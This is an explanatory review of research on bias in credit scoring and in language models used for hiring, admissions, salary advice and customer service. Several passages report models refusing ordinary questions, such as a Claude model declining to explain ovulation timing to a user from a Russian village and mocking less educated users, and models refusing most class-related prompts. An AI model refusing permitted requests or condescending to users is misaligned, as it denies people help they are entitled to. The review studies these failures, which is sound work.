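The test compares profits, because a lender that judges risk accurately charges riskier borrowers more and should earn about the same from each group. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, a difference of about $80 a year on each $10,000 outstanding. The fact that the platform wanted higher returns on riskier loans cannot explain this gap, because men were the riskier group and loans to them should therefore have returned slightly more.

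Coots and colleagues used profits because default rates can differ between groups even when a lender judges risk accurately and applies one cutoff to everyone. Kelley and colleagues based their measure on the share of approved borrowers who repay, which can differ for the same reason. Their estimate of 2.8 may therefore partly reflect different mixes of risk among men and women.

The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a similar model on the same inputs. Without sex as an input, the model overestimated women's risk, and adding sex corrected the error. The researchers note that US fair lending law forbids this correction. They inferred sex from first names, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, since some men will have been counted as women and some women as men.

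USAID (2024), the US government's foreign aid agency, found that training separate credit models for men and women can expand women's access to credit without harming a lender's portfolio. An earlier study covered in Finextra's *Gendered credit scoring increases women's chance of credit acceptance* also found that women benefited when the model included gender, though its researchers warned against assuming the same for other groups and types of credit.

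In Coots and colleagues' data, loans to Black borrowers returned only 7.7%, because the model underestimated their risk. Adding race would have made the model more accurate but raised those borrowers' interest rates. Adding age can likewise hurt older people where they do worse on the predicted outcome, as in the Austrian job-chances model. Leaving sex out of credit models seems to hurt women in several markets, but that does not justify adding every sensitive trait to every model.

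### Which correlated inputs to keep

If almost any input can reveal a trait such as sex or age, deleting every input that correlates with one would leave hardly any useful models. Income, debts and work history all differ on average between men and women and between young and old, but they also help predict who can repay a loan. A correlation with a group is a reason to examine an input, but it isn't enough to determine whether the input is legitimate.

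The employer can check whether an input still predicts the outcome within each group. In its data, a career break lowers the rating by 2 points among both men and women, so it contains some information of its own. A first name that is common among women would lower predicted ratings in the whole workforce but predict nothing among women alone, so the employer should drop it. The employer could keep the career break, but at a weight of −2 rather than −6. To find that weight, it has to include sex when it estimates the coefficients, even if it then scores every applicant as though they were the same sex.

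The imaginary lender can test length of credit history in the same way. If people with long histories repay more often than people with short ones, both among those over 60 and among those in their twenties, credit history helps predict repayment beyond what age alone predicts. If the difference disappears within each age group, the lender has been using credit history as a proxy for age.

The check cannot detect a prejudiced label. If managers unfairly mark down career breaks in both sexes, a career break will pass easily. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides people, because a career break might predict the outcome among women only because it separates mothers from women without children. A lender that is not allowed to record sex has to guess it from names before it can run the check.

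Morse (2018) proposes a stricter condition for lending. Suppose a lender cannot see applicants' wealth but knows which high school they attended, which correlates with wealth. Morse would allow the lender to use the school only if any difference in its effect on protected groups comes entirely from its correlation with wealth or another hidden economic factor. An analyst with a sample that records wealth could test this by checking whether school still predicts membership in a protected group among equally wealthy applicants. If it does, the school carries more than financial information and fails the condition.

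An input must also be useful enough to justify its side effects. After launching Apple Card, Goldman Sachs gave some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance based on which Apple devices they had bought and how they had paid for them. Buying expensive electronics presumably tracks income. The bank ended the programme because the data did not make its decisions more accurate, so it did not have to weigh accuracy against fairness.

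None of this gives poor applicants much protection. Under Morse's condition, a lender may legitimately estimate wealth, so a school or postcode that reveals only that someone is poor would pass. The check within groups is somewhat more demanding, because a postcode would have to predict repayment among people with similar incomes. It might well do so, for example because local jobs are insecure. The lender would then have a statistically sound reason to charge a low-paid worker in a poor district more than an equally low-paid worker elsewhere.

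## Language models as judges of job and college applicants

An employer that asks a chatbot to sort résumés usually gives it no past cases to learn from, whereas a lender trains its credit model on its own past customers. If the chatbot treats men and women differently, the cause is mostly how its developer trained it. That training has two main stages.

In pretraining, the developer trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The predictions are scored against the words people wrote, so picking up the writers' stereotypes makes the model more accurate. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model using human or machine judgments of which answers are better. If raters mark down answers that belittle women, post-training should weaken the stereotypes from web text. But the adjustment may go past equal treatment and favour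 women.

### Stereotypes from web text

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women were younger than men, on average, in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, whose real ages are public, the gap averaged 6.5 years. In Google's images, the gap tended to be wider for jobs with higher status and pay.

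Nine language models trained on web text showed the same pattern. One was GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model that had no post-training. Across 3,495 jobs and other social roles, the more strongly GPT-2 Large associated a role with men, the more strongly it associated that role with old age, with a correlation of 0.87.

To test whether a chatbot would repeat the stereotype of women as younger and less experienced than men, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. Post-training had evidently not removed the stereotype.

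GPT-4o mini then scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, by about 0.04 points a year after the researchers accounted for occupation and name, and they rose faster for men. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men, so the model was not simply biased against older applicants or against women.

These scores can't show how GPT-4o mini would treat two people with the same record. An older applicant's résumé normally lists more experience, which a fair recruiter might also reward. To isolate the effect of sex or age, a researcher has to keep the rest of the résumé the same.

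### The matched-pair test

In a matched-pair test, researchers submit two applications that differ only in the trait being studied. Economists have tested human employers this way for decades by sending fictitious applications to real vacancies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to language models, citing the discrimination lawsuit against the screening-software company Workday.

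The study used about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs, with applicant profiles written to go with them. The profiles came in pairs with the same education, employment history and age, but one had a man's name and the other a woman's. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs.

In most pairs, both applicants get the same answer, which reveals nothing about bias. The informative pairs are the discordant ones, in which one applicant gets a "yes" and the other a "no". Let b be the number of pairs in which only the man succeeds and c the number in which only the woman does. The gap in selection rates is (b − c) divided by the total number of pairs. If sex made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and b and c would be about equal. McNemar's statistic measures how far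 they are from equal:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone would push this above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 1,750 and c was 827. The difference of 923 pairs is a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. The statistic is 922² / 2,577, or about 330, so chance is an implausible explanation. The man and the woman still got the same answer in about 95% of pairs, so the test was large enough to detect a bias that changes the outcome for few applicants.

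The other 12 models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias all date from 2024 or later. Ten of them favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no detectable gap. The 0.18-point gap may be due to chance, because it is not statistically significant after the usual correction for testing many models at once.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training reversed an initial bias, and that developers have since moved their models closer to neutral. Models that favoured women also tended to favour applicants with distinctively Black names, which is consistent with a common cause. The reversal is well supported, but post-training as its cause is still a hypothesis. The evidence for the initial bias comes from a single 2023 model, and developers may also have changed their pretraining text between versions. Settling the question would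 require comparing the same models before and after post-training.

### Why other designs give other answers

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, showed 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate suited a job better. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so neither sex had better CVs overall. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 picked women more often than men. Out of every 100 pairs, the models picked the woman both times in about 14 more pairs than they picked the man both times.

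The preference for women almost disappeared when the same models rated each CV alone on a scale from 1 to 10. A tiny preference can decide a choice between two similar candidates while barely affecting their scores. If a model rated a woman at 7.1 and an equally good man at 7.0, both would pass a cutoff of 6, but the woman would be chosen in a direct comparison. An employer that interviews everyone above a cutoff would therefore see much less of this bias than one that asks a model to pick a single winner.

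The models favored women overall but still showed some stereotyping. Their preference for women was stronger in professions that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) extends the method to other decisions. Twenty models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when being chosen was good for the person, as with promotions, mortgages and university places. They chose the man 51.3% of the time, close to parity, when being chosen was bad, as with layoffs and evictions. If the models simply rated women as more capable, they should also have picked men for layoffs noticeably more often than women.

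An earlier study found the opposite. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, summarise their 2024 experiment with three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of answering questions. The researchers measured how closely each résumé's numbers matched those of a job description and selected the closest 10%. They ran 27 tests, one for each model in each of nine occupations. Men's names had the advantage in 14 tests (51.9%) and women's names in three (11.1%), while the other ten showed no difference.

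Developers train embedding models mainly to place related texts close together, so these models may lack the corrections that chatbots receive in post-training. That would explain why men did better, though the experiment did not test this.

The result also depends on what the model is asked to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbot models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

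Much of this gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test that used the same descriptions for men and women, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert.

Several of these studies tested GPT-4o mini, and whether it favours men or women depends on the task. It chose women more often in Rozado's CV contests, estimated higher salaries for men in Keita and colleagues' test, and gave older men the highest scores in Guilbeault and colleagues'. These results can all be correct. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what employers pay, and many employers pay men more, whereas choosing between two candidates is closer to judging merit.

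Small changes to the prompt also affect bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. An employer that tests a model with a bare prompt may therefore underestimate its bias in use.

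### Forced choices and hidden names

A test can also produce a disparity that has little to do with the applicants' identity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open models compare résumés that were identical except for a closing section, which could hint at the applicant's ethnic background. When they forbade ties, a comparison with applicants of Anglo background gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the 0.8 warning level. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared.

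When a model compares two applicants, a ratio of 0.39 means that one side wins about 28 times in 100. If the model finds no difference in 95 of 100 pairs but still has to name a winner, some irrelevant habit, such as choosing the first résumé or the fuller one, will decide those 95 pairs, and the ratio will mostly measure that habit. Chen and Xiao's models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. They also preferred a closing section with no ethnic hints to one that suggested any ethnic group, including Anglo. When the models scored résumés individually, ethnic background changed the score by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

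The experiment concerned ethnicity, but the same problem applies to Rozado's CV comparisons, which also required models to pick a winner. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, so position had about twice as much influence as sex. Rozado cancelled the position effect by swapping the names, and the preference for women disappeared when neutral labels replaced the names. The names therefore influenced the choices, but banning ties probably makes their influence look larger. This problem cannot explain Gao and colleagues' results, because their models judged one applicant at a time.

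Hiding names worked as a remedy on Rozado's artificial CVs, which contained no other signs of sex, but real résumés are harder to anonymize. Chen and Xiao's résumés had no names and all listed the same language skills, yet the models identified the intended ethnic group about 76% of the time from descriptions of activities and interests. When the hints were faint, the success rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Résumés can reveal sex in the same way, as Amazon's did.

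### Picking the better applicant

A screener can treat all groups alike and still fail to recognise a good applicant. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with pairs of résumés for which the right answer was known. The researchers used language models to write résumés that met the requirements of 186 real job descriptions. They then made better versions by adding qualifications the employer preferred, and worse ones by removing qualifications it required. The models being tested could choose either applicant or declare a tie.

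The table shows how often five of the nine models chose the better applicant. The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

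Most models wrongly rated two applicants as equal more often than they chose the worse one. On real résumés from an online forum, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average.

The researchers also compared equally qualified applicants, for whom the right answer was a tie. Many models often picked a winner anyway. When the models were required to pick a winner, white men tended to win least often, although GPT-5 was nearly even. Castleman and colleagues suspect that post-training has overcorrected for earlier biases, and they call this overcorrection "over-alignment".

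When one applicant was better qualified, however, the models overrated the weaker applicant at similar rates regardless of that person's race or sex. Race and sex seem to matter mainly when applicants are about equally qualified. This limits the harm, but a popular job can attract hundreds of such applicants.

This test defines merit as having more of the qualifications in the job description, and a model passes by identifying the applicant who does. Nobody checked whether such applicants do the job better. If an employer requires a degree that the job does not need, an accurate screener will enforce that requirement more consistently than a less accurate one.

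### Older applicants

There is little evidence on age, and it is inconsistent. In *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, Blackham (2026) describes posing as a technology employer who wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas" and asking ChatGPT which age group to hire. ChatGPT suggested people aged 21 to 45. Some months later, the same test produced "30s–50s". The wording of the request invites an answer that favours the young, and a few prompts cannot show how a model would treat an actual older applicant.

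*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put two opposite statements to ten models in 12 languages. One was that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and the other was the reverse. Nine models leaned towards older workers and one showed no significant lean. Most of the effects were small.

Guey and colleagues describe most models as weakly agreeing that older workers are the better choice. But their scoring formula produces the published averages only if most models disagreed with both the statement favouring older workers and the one favouring younger workers, and disagreed more strongly with the second. A model that objects to sweeping claims about age might still mark down a 60-year-old's résumé.

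Models showed the opposite bias in programming tasks. *FairCoder* (2025) tested models on coding tasks that involve decisions about people, such as writing functions that score job candidates, and most models favoured younger candidates. Writing such code differs from reading a résumé, but the bias matters if an employer uses a chatbot to build its screening software.

Human recruiters are not neutral either. In the hiring experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), applicants of about 60 with no AI skills were substantially less likely to get an interview than 32-year-olds. The older applicants' estimated chance of an interview was about 30% for graphic designers and 38% for software engineers. A language model that treats older applicants unequally could still be less biased against them than human recruiters are.

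A better test of the models would change only an applicant's graduation date. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) uses this design, with dates that imply an age under 35 or over 45, and tests ten open models with and without post-training. Its broader subject is the risk that different models share the same biases. An older applicant who faces one prejudiced recruiter can try another firm, but if many firms use models with similar biases, the same person may be rejected everywhere.

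### Poorer applicants

Résumés rarely reveal an applicant's income, but US college applications often contain strong clues. Applicants from poor families can have the application fee waived, and many forms ask whether an applicant's parents went to college. For *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 fictitious applicants with realistic links between income, grades and activities. They had four small open models act as admissions officers for 60 US colleges.

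The models favoured poorer applicants even after the researchers accounted for academic performance. A fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87 in the three models that admitted enough applicants to compare. That would raise a 20% chance of admission to between 32% and 59%. Being the first in the family to attend college also helped considerably. When selecting for highly selective colleges, one model, Gemma, was over four times as likely to admit top-performing applicants from the poorest fifth as equally strong applicants from the richest fifth.

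Less direct signs of poverty had a small effect in the opposite direction. The models slightly preferred applicants from private schools, and each step up a five-point scale of postcode income raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%. This may be because post-training makes models respond to explicit labels of disadvantage but leaves subtler associations from web text intact. Rozado's results fit this explanation: adding a line that stated each candidate's sex raised the share of women chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%. If the explanation is correct, poor job applicants may benefit little, because job applications rarely include anything like a fee waiver.

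Asking the models to explain their decisions generally weakened the effects of fee waivers and family background, and it changed many individual decisions. Models often reversed a rejection by citing hardship. They also sometimes penalised strong applicants for having faced no hardship, which Nghiem and colleagues point out real admissions officers are not supposed to do.

Results differ again on other tasks. In *FairCoder*'s programming tests, every model scored students whose parents had advanced degrees above first-generation college students. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that when models advised students instead of judging them, they steered those with a "low-class" profile towards less prestigious universities. The admissions audit is the largest of these tests, but it used invented applicants without essays and models of only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave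 differently.

### Résumés that the model wrote itself

Poorer and older applicants could also lose out for a reason unrelated to their background. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang examined what happens when applicants and employers use the same language model. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools were common and had several models write their own versions. Each model then compared its version with the original.

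Most of the models favored their own writing, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The researchers' measure of bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. If 10 of every 100 self-written résumés made the shortlist, 12 to 16 of every 100 written with the employer's model would. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

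Applicants may gain much of the advantage by using any language model, even if the employer uses a different one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference between résumés they had written and those written by other models, although DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own to Llama's.

Xu and colleagues did not study who uses these tools, so their results do not show that older or poorer people lose out. Basic chatbots are often free, which should limit the effect of income. But someone who lacks a computer, or has never used a chatbot, is more likely to submit a résumé in their own words. A matched-pair test that changes only the name would not detect this disadvantage, because both résumés have the same style.

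Employers can reduce the problem with two simple measures. They can tell the model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its content, or they can combine the model's verdict with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising that model's writing. In tests, these measures reduced the preference for machine-written résumés by 17% to 63%.

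## How well language models serve poorer, older and less educated users

A chatbot can put a user at a disadvantage without selecting or rejecting anyone. For example, it can give one person a worse answer about how to dispute a bill than another user would get.

Language models can serve poorer, older and less educated users worse for several reasons. A user's writing may differ from the text in the model's training data, so the model misreads the request. The model may also guess who is asking. People explain things differently to a professor than to someone who left school at 14, and a model that has learned to predict their writing may do the same, sometimes making its answers less accurate. Post-training can add to the problem, because the raters who judge a model's answers may not resemble its users. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) suggest in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately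 Impacts Vulnerable Users* that raters who know little about a topic prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model trained on such ratings could learn to give less accurate answers to less educated users.

Answer quality is separate from access to the technology and from how much people use it. A fairer model would not help a pensioner who has no internet connection.

### The same question with a different biography

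Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy depends on who seems to be asking. They put a short user biography before 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The more educated users included a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston and an Indian astrophysicist with imperfect English. The less educated users were Jimmy, who fixes old cars in a small Texas town, and Alexei, who does the same in a Russian village and writes in broken English.

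All three models in the study did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for the less educated users than with no user biography. The drop was largest for the user with both little education and weak English.

These biographies differ in much more than education, so the researchers also wrote pairs with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

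| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| Educated American | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Less educated American | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Educated Iranian | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Less educated Iranian | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 showed no meaningful gap here, although it lost two to three percentage points on the same questions with another set of less educated biographies. Claude was slightly less accurate for the less educated American and far less accurate for the less educated Iranian. Llama, a much smaller model, was less accurate with every biography than with none, and less accurate for the educated American than for the less educated one. This looks more like an effect of adding irrelevant text than bias against less educated users.

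Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography and 3.0% of those from less educated Americans. Lack of education alone therefore did not raise its refusal rate. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users. Claude sometimes imitated the user's broken English. It also declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, a question it answered correctly for others.

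Sex made a smaller difference. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, changing a man's name to a woman's lowered Claude's TruthfulQA score by about two points on average.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented this work at AAAI 2026, a major AI conference, but posted the first version in June 2024. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other two models from early 2024, so the results apply to systems several generations old. The researchers also acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effects, and that people rarely introduce themselves this way before asking a question.

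### Newer models

In *Who's Asking?* (2025), Akpinar, Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on six models, the newest from early 2025. They put a one-line description of the user before factual questions whose answers do not depend on who asks. For three Claude models, they also varied the user's apparent reading level. On biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 41% of the time for advanced readers and 31% for beginners. For the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 52% and 51%. On graduate-level science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better for advanced readers (54%) than for beginners (49%).

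Some failures had little to do with social standing. One model refused to answer a retired charity worker's question about Parkinson's disease, and a model also told an orthodontist that it could not answer a question about a river because its knowledge was in dentistry. Both refusals seem to have been caused by a mismatch between the user's background and the subject of the question. Any user can trigger such a refusal, though people with little formal education would presumably do so more often when they ask about technical subjects.

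Instructing the model to act as an objective question-answering assistant helped considerably. On one set of short factual questions, adding an irrelevant user description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% without the instruction and by 0.3% with it. Newer models thus appear less sensitive to who is asking, and developers can easily reduce the remaining sensitivity. But neither study tested the leading models of 2026, so the size of the gap in those models is unknown.

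### How class affects use and phrasing

Most people never tell a chatbot about their background, but their writing may still reveal something about them. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in the United Kingdom and the United States and collected 6,482 prompts they had previously sent to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a social ladder from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted steps 1 to 3 as lower class and 8 to 10 as upper class.

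Daily smartphone use was similar in all classes, but middle- and upper-class participants were more likely to use a laptop or tablet every day. Lower-class participants used chatbots less often, and more for entertainment and general questions, while the other groups used them more for work, study, writing and coding.

Prompts also differed in phrasing, averaging 27.0 words among lower-class participants, 22.3 among middle-class participants and 18.4 among upper-class participants. Lower-class participants used more concrete language and more often wrote "hello" and "thank you". Bassignana and colleagues worry that models may respond less well to such prompts, but the survey did not measure answer quality. Longer prompts might even get better answers if the extra words add useful context. The participants came from an online survey platform, so the results do not cover people who are offline.

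*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether a prompt's phrasing affects the quality of the response. The researchers used a model to translate each of a set of real Chinese requests for writing help into several English versions of varying fluency, then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling, on a four-point scale raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

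Going from the bottom of the fluency scale to the top would therefore raise scores by 0.12 to 0.42 points per aspect, compared with about 0.21 for making a model ten times larger. These effects are modest, and the scores came from another language model whose ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

Part of the effect may not be unfair. Content was one of the aspects that mattered most, and prompts that scored low on it were vague or underdeveloped. People, like machines, often give worse answers to vague requests. But mechanics (spelling and punctuation) mattered about as much, and missing information cannot easily explain that. The study concerns people writing in a second language, so applying it to poorer native speakers requires some caution.

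### Whether a model should match the user's style

Zhou and colleagues also found that models mirrored a user's weak organisation and limited vocabulary, but did not copy spelling or grammar mistakes into their responses. Someone who asks for help with a job application because they write poorly may therefore get a weaker letter than a fluent writer would.

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, found that four models, including GPT-5, adapted their style only slightly to the writer's class. They gave the models the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube video captions, then compared the models' continuations with the originals on 94 features of style. When the prompt stated the writer's class, the models tended to caricature it. All four used shorter words than real lower-class writers when imitating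 that class, and longer words than real upper-class writers when imitating theirs. With longer extracts, the models matched the upper-class style better than the lower-class one.

The researchers inferred class from each forum's subject, using forums about poverty and frugality for the lower class and forums about hobbies such as golf and sailing for the upper class. Many golfers are not rich, so some of the labels are surely wrong.

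Both complaints can be right because people want different things from a model. Someone posting in a forum may want to sound like themselves, while someone writing to a landlord's lawyer may want to sound like a lawyer. Matching the user's style helps the first person but hurts the second, so researchers can't measure how well a model serves poorer users by how well it adapts to their style.

### Advice on what salary to ask for

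Factual questions have the same right answer for everyone, so a model can't treat users very differently without making an obvious mistake. Its advice can vary more before an error is obvious. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) compared how four commercial and open models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, handled both.

The researchers first told each model to answer 1,800 exam questions as a person of a given sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only five showed a significant difference in accuracy, and two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers then had the user state their sex and ask whether their own answer was right. In every case with a significant difference, the model answered "yes" more often to a woman than to a man, even when the user's answer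 was wrong.

Finally, users asked what salary to request in negotiations for junior and senior jobs in Denver, Colorado, across five fields. The models often suggested substantially less for women than for men applying for the same job. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 (28%) showed a significant difference. Only 40 compared men with women, and the rest concerned ethnicity and migrant status, so the 28% doesn't show how common the gap was for women. The paper charts the dollar amounts but gives no average gap for women. When the researchers combined traits, a male Asian expatriate got significantly higher suggestions than a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 tests.

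These users were asking for an opening offer, which the employer can bargain down. That weakens the defence that lower figures for women are realistic forecasts of pay, like the salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' test. A woman who follows the advice starts from a lower number and may end up with lower pay, which would help perpetuate the pay gap that such forecasts reflect.

Few people would mention their sex, ethnicity and migrant status in a question about pay, but an assistant with a memory may already know these things from earlier conversations, as Sorokovikova and colleagues point out. A woman could mention her sex in March and get a lower salary suggestion in May. She would have no sign that the two were connected and no way to see what the assistant would have told a man. Poole-Dayan and colleagues raised a similar concern about ChatGPT's memory feature. Neither group tested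 an assistant with a memory, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

### Questions that pit social classes against each other

*SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models for class bias more directly, by asking them to choose between social classes. In one prompt, models must choose which of two people a firm should hire for a client-facing job based on first impressions of their clothing, but are told only each person's social class. The researchers wrote 40 such questions, used each with six pairs of classes, and gave the resulting 240 prompts to 13 models, collecting 3,120 responses.

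Two annotators classified each response. They counted it as biased if it favored one class, repeated a stereotype or treated class as a sign of competence, and as unbiased if it refused to choose, challenged the premise or described a prejudice without endorsing it. The rate of biased responses ranged from 0.42% for Claude Haiku 4.5, or one response in 240, to 33.75% for Mistral Small, or 81 in 240. Rates for OpenAI's models were between 5% and 7%.

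Much of this range reflects how readily the models refuse. Anthropic's models refused over 80% of the prompts and Mistral's under 20%. Refusing is a good response to a question with no fair answer, but in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test it was the failure that hurt less educated users. A developer could improve a model's SocioEval score by making it more cautious about anything to do with class, and so make it less helpful to a poor person with an ordinary question.

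The overall rates also combine responses that favour richer people with those that favour poorer ones. The rate was 18.9% for upper class against upper-middle class but only 10.6% for upper class against working class, which does not support Kumar and colleagues' claim that bias was strongest between distant classes. Models may have been more willing to choose when neither person was poor.

All six authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells tools for testing and securing AI systems. The company presumably paid for the research and has an interest in showing that models need such testing. That is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the study, though the results don't make the industry as a whole look good or bad.

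### Older users and automated customer service

The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026) cites research by AARP, an American organisation for older people, which found that use of generative AI among people aged 50 and over rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. However, the charity Age UK estimates that almost 6 million people aged 65 and over in the United Kingdom are either offline or unable to use the internet safely and successfully.

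The best evidence on how automated customer service works for older people comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). In the study, real people typed to an AI agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to complete tasks such as returning an order. A task succeeded only if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's records and gave the customer all the information requested. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

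| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49% | 41% |
| 35–54 | 52% | 40% |
| 55 and over | 52% | 33% |

Among speakers of Standard American English, the oldest group did at least as well as the youngest. Among speakers of African American Vernacular English, success fell with age, but the oldest group had only 22 people, who completed four tasks each, so the decline could be due to chance. The 19-point gap between the oldest speakers of the two dialects is too large to dismiss as chance. An audit that compared only age groups would have missed much of this gap.

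The participants were all comfortable enough online to join a paid study, and the researchers told them what to ask for, which is easier than describing one's own problem. Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, had 27 older adults keep diaries of their requests for technical help and found that these were often too long, incomplete, too specific or not specific enough. *ElderBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate a phone for the user, notes that such agents usually expect explicit, standard commands, whereas older people are more likely to give background and refer to things ambiguously.

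When Sharifi and colleagues had a language model clarify and rephrase the older adults' requests, younger helpers understood them better. A customer service system could similarly restate the user's problem and ask the user to confirm it before acting.

Even a correct answer may be hard to use. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) cites research in which older adults had particular difficulty working out unfamiliar words from context, so unexplained jargon is likely to confuse them more than younger users. But oversimplified answers can be insulting. *GrandGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests for older people's conversations with chatbots, lists "elderspeak", or talking to older adults as if they were toddlers, among the things a chatbot should not produce. There is little evidence on how often chatbots do this.

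Opinion surveys are easier to find but less informative. FF News' *Age vs. AI* (2025) reports that in a survey by the pension provider PensionBee, 45% of people over 65 did not fully trust AI to give accurate financial guidance, compared with 33% of younger people. Yet Retail Customer Experience's *Older consumers most loyal to AI customer service* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of people aged 60 and over would keep using an automated system that reliably solved their problems, a higher share than in any younger group. That survey came from Parloa, which sells such systems. The two results are compatible because Parloa asked people to assume that the system worked.

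### Invented users and real ones

Most of the evidence in this area comes from invented users, which are cheap and let researchers change one trait at a time. Seshadri and colleagues checked how well one kind of invented user, a language model playing the customer, predicts what happens to real people. They sorted tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated

error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the success rate with human users at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it managed only 39% with Americans. The average error was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.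 Simulated users were also more polite than real people and asked more questions.

A company that tested its customer service agent only on simulated customers would therefore misjudge how well it serves everyone, and most of all a group it already serves badly. Giving the simulated customers an identity might not fix this. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models answered opinion questions as members of different social groups, and two of the models were further from the groups' real opinions than a random baseline.

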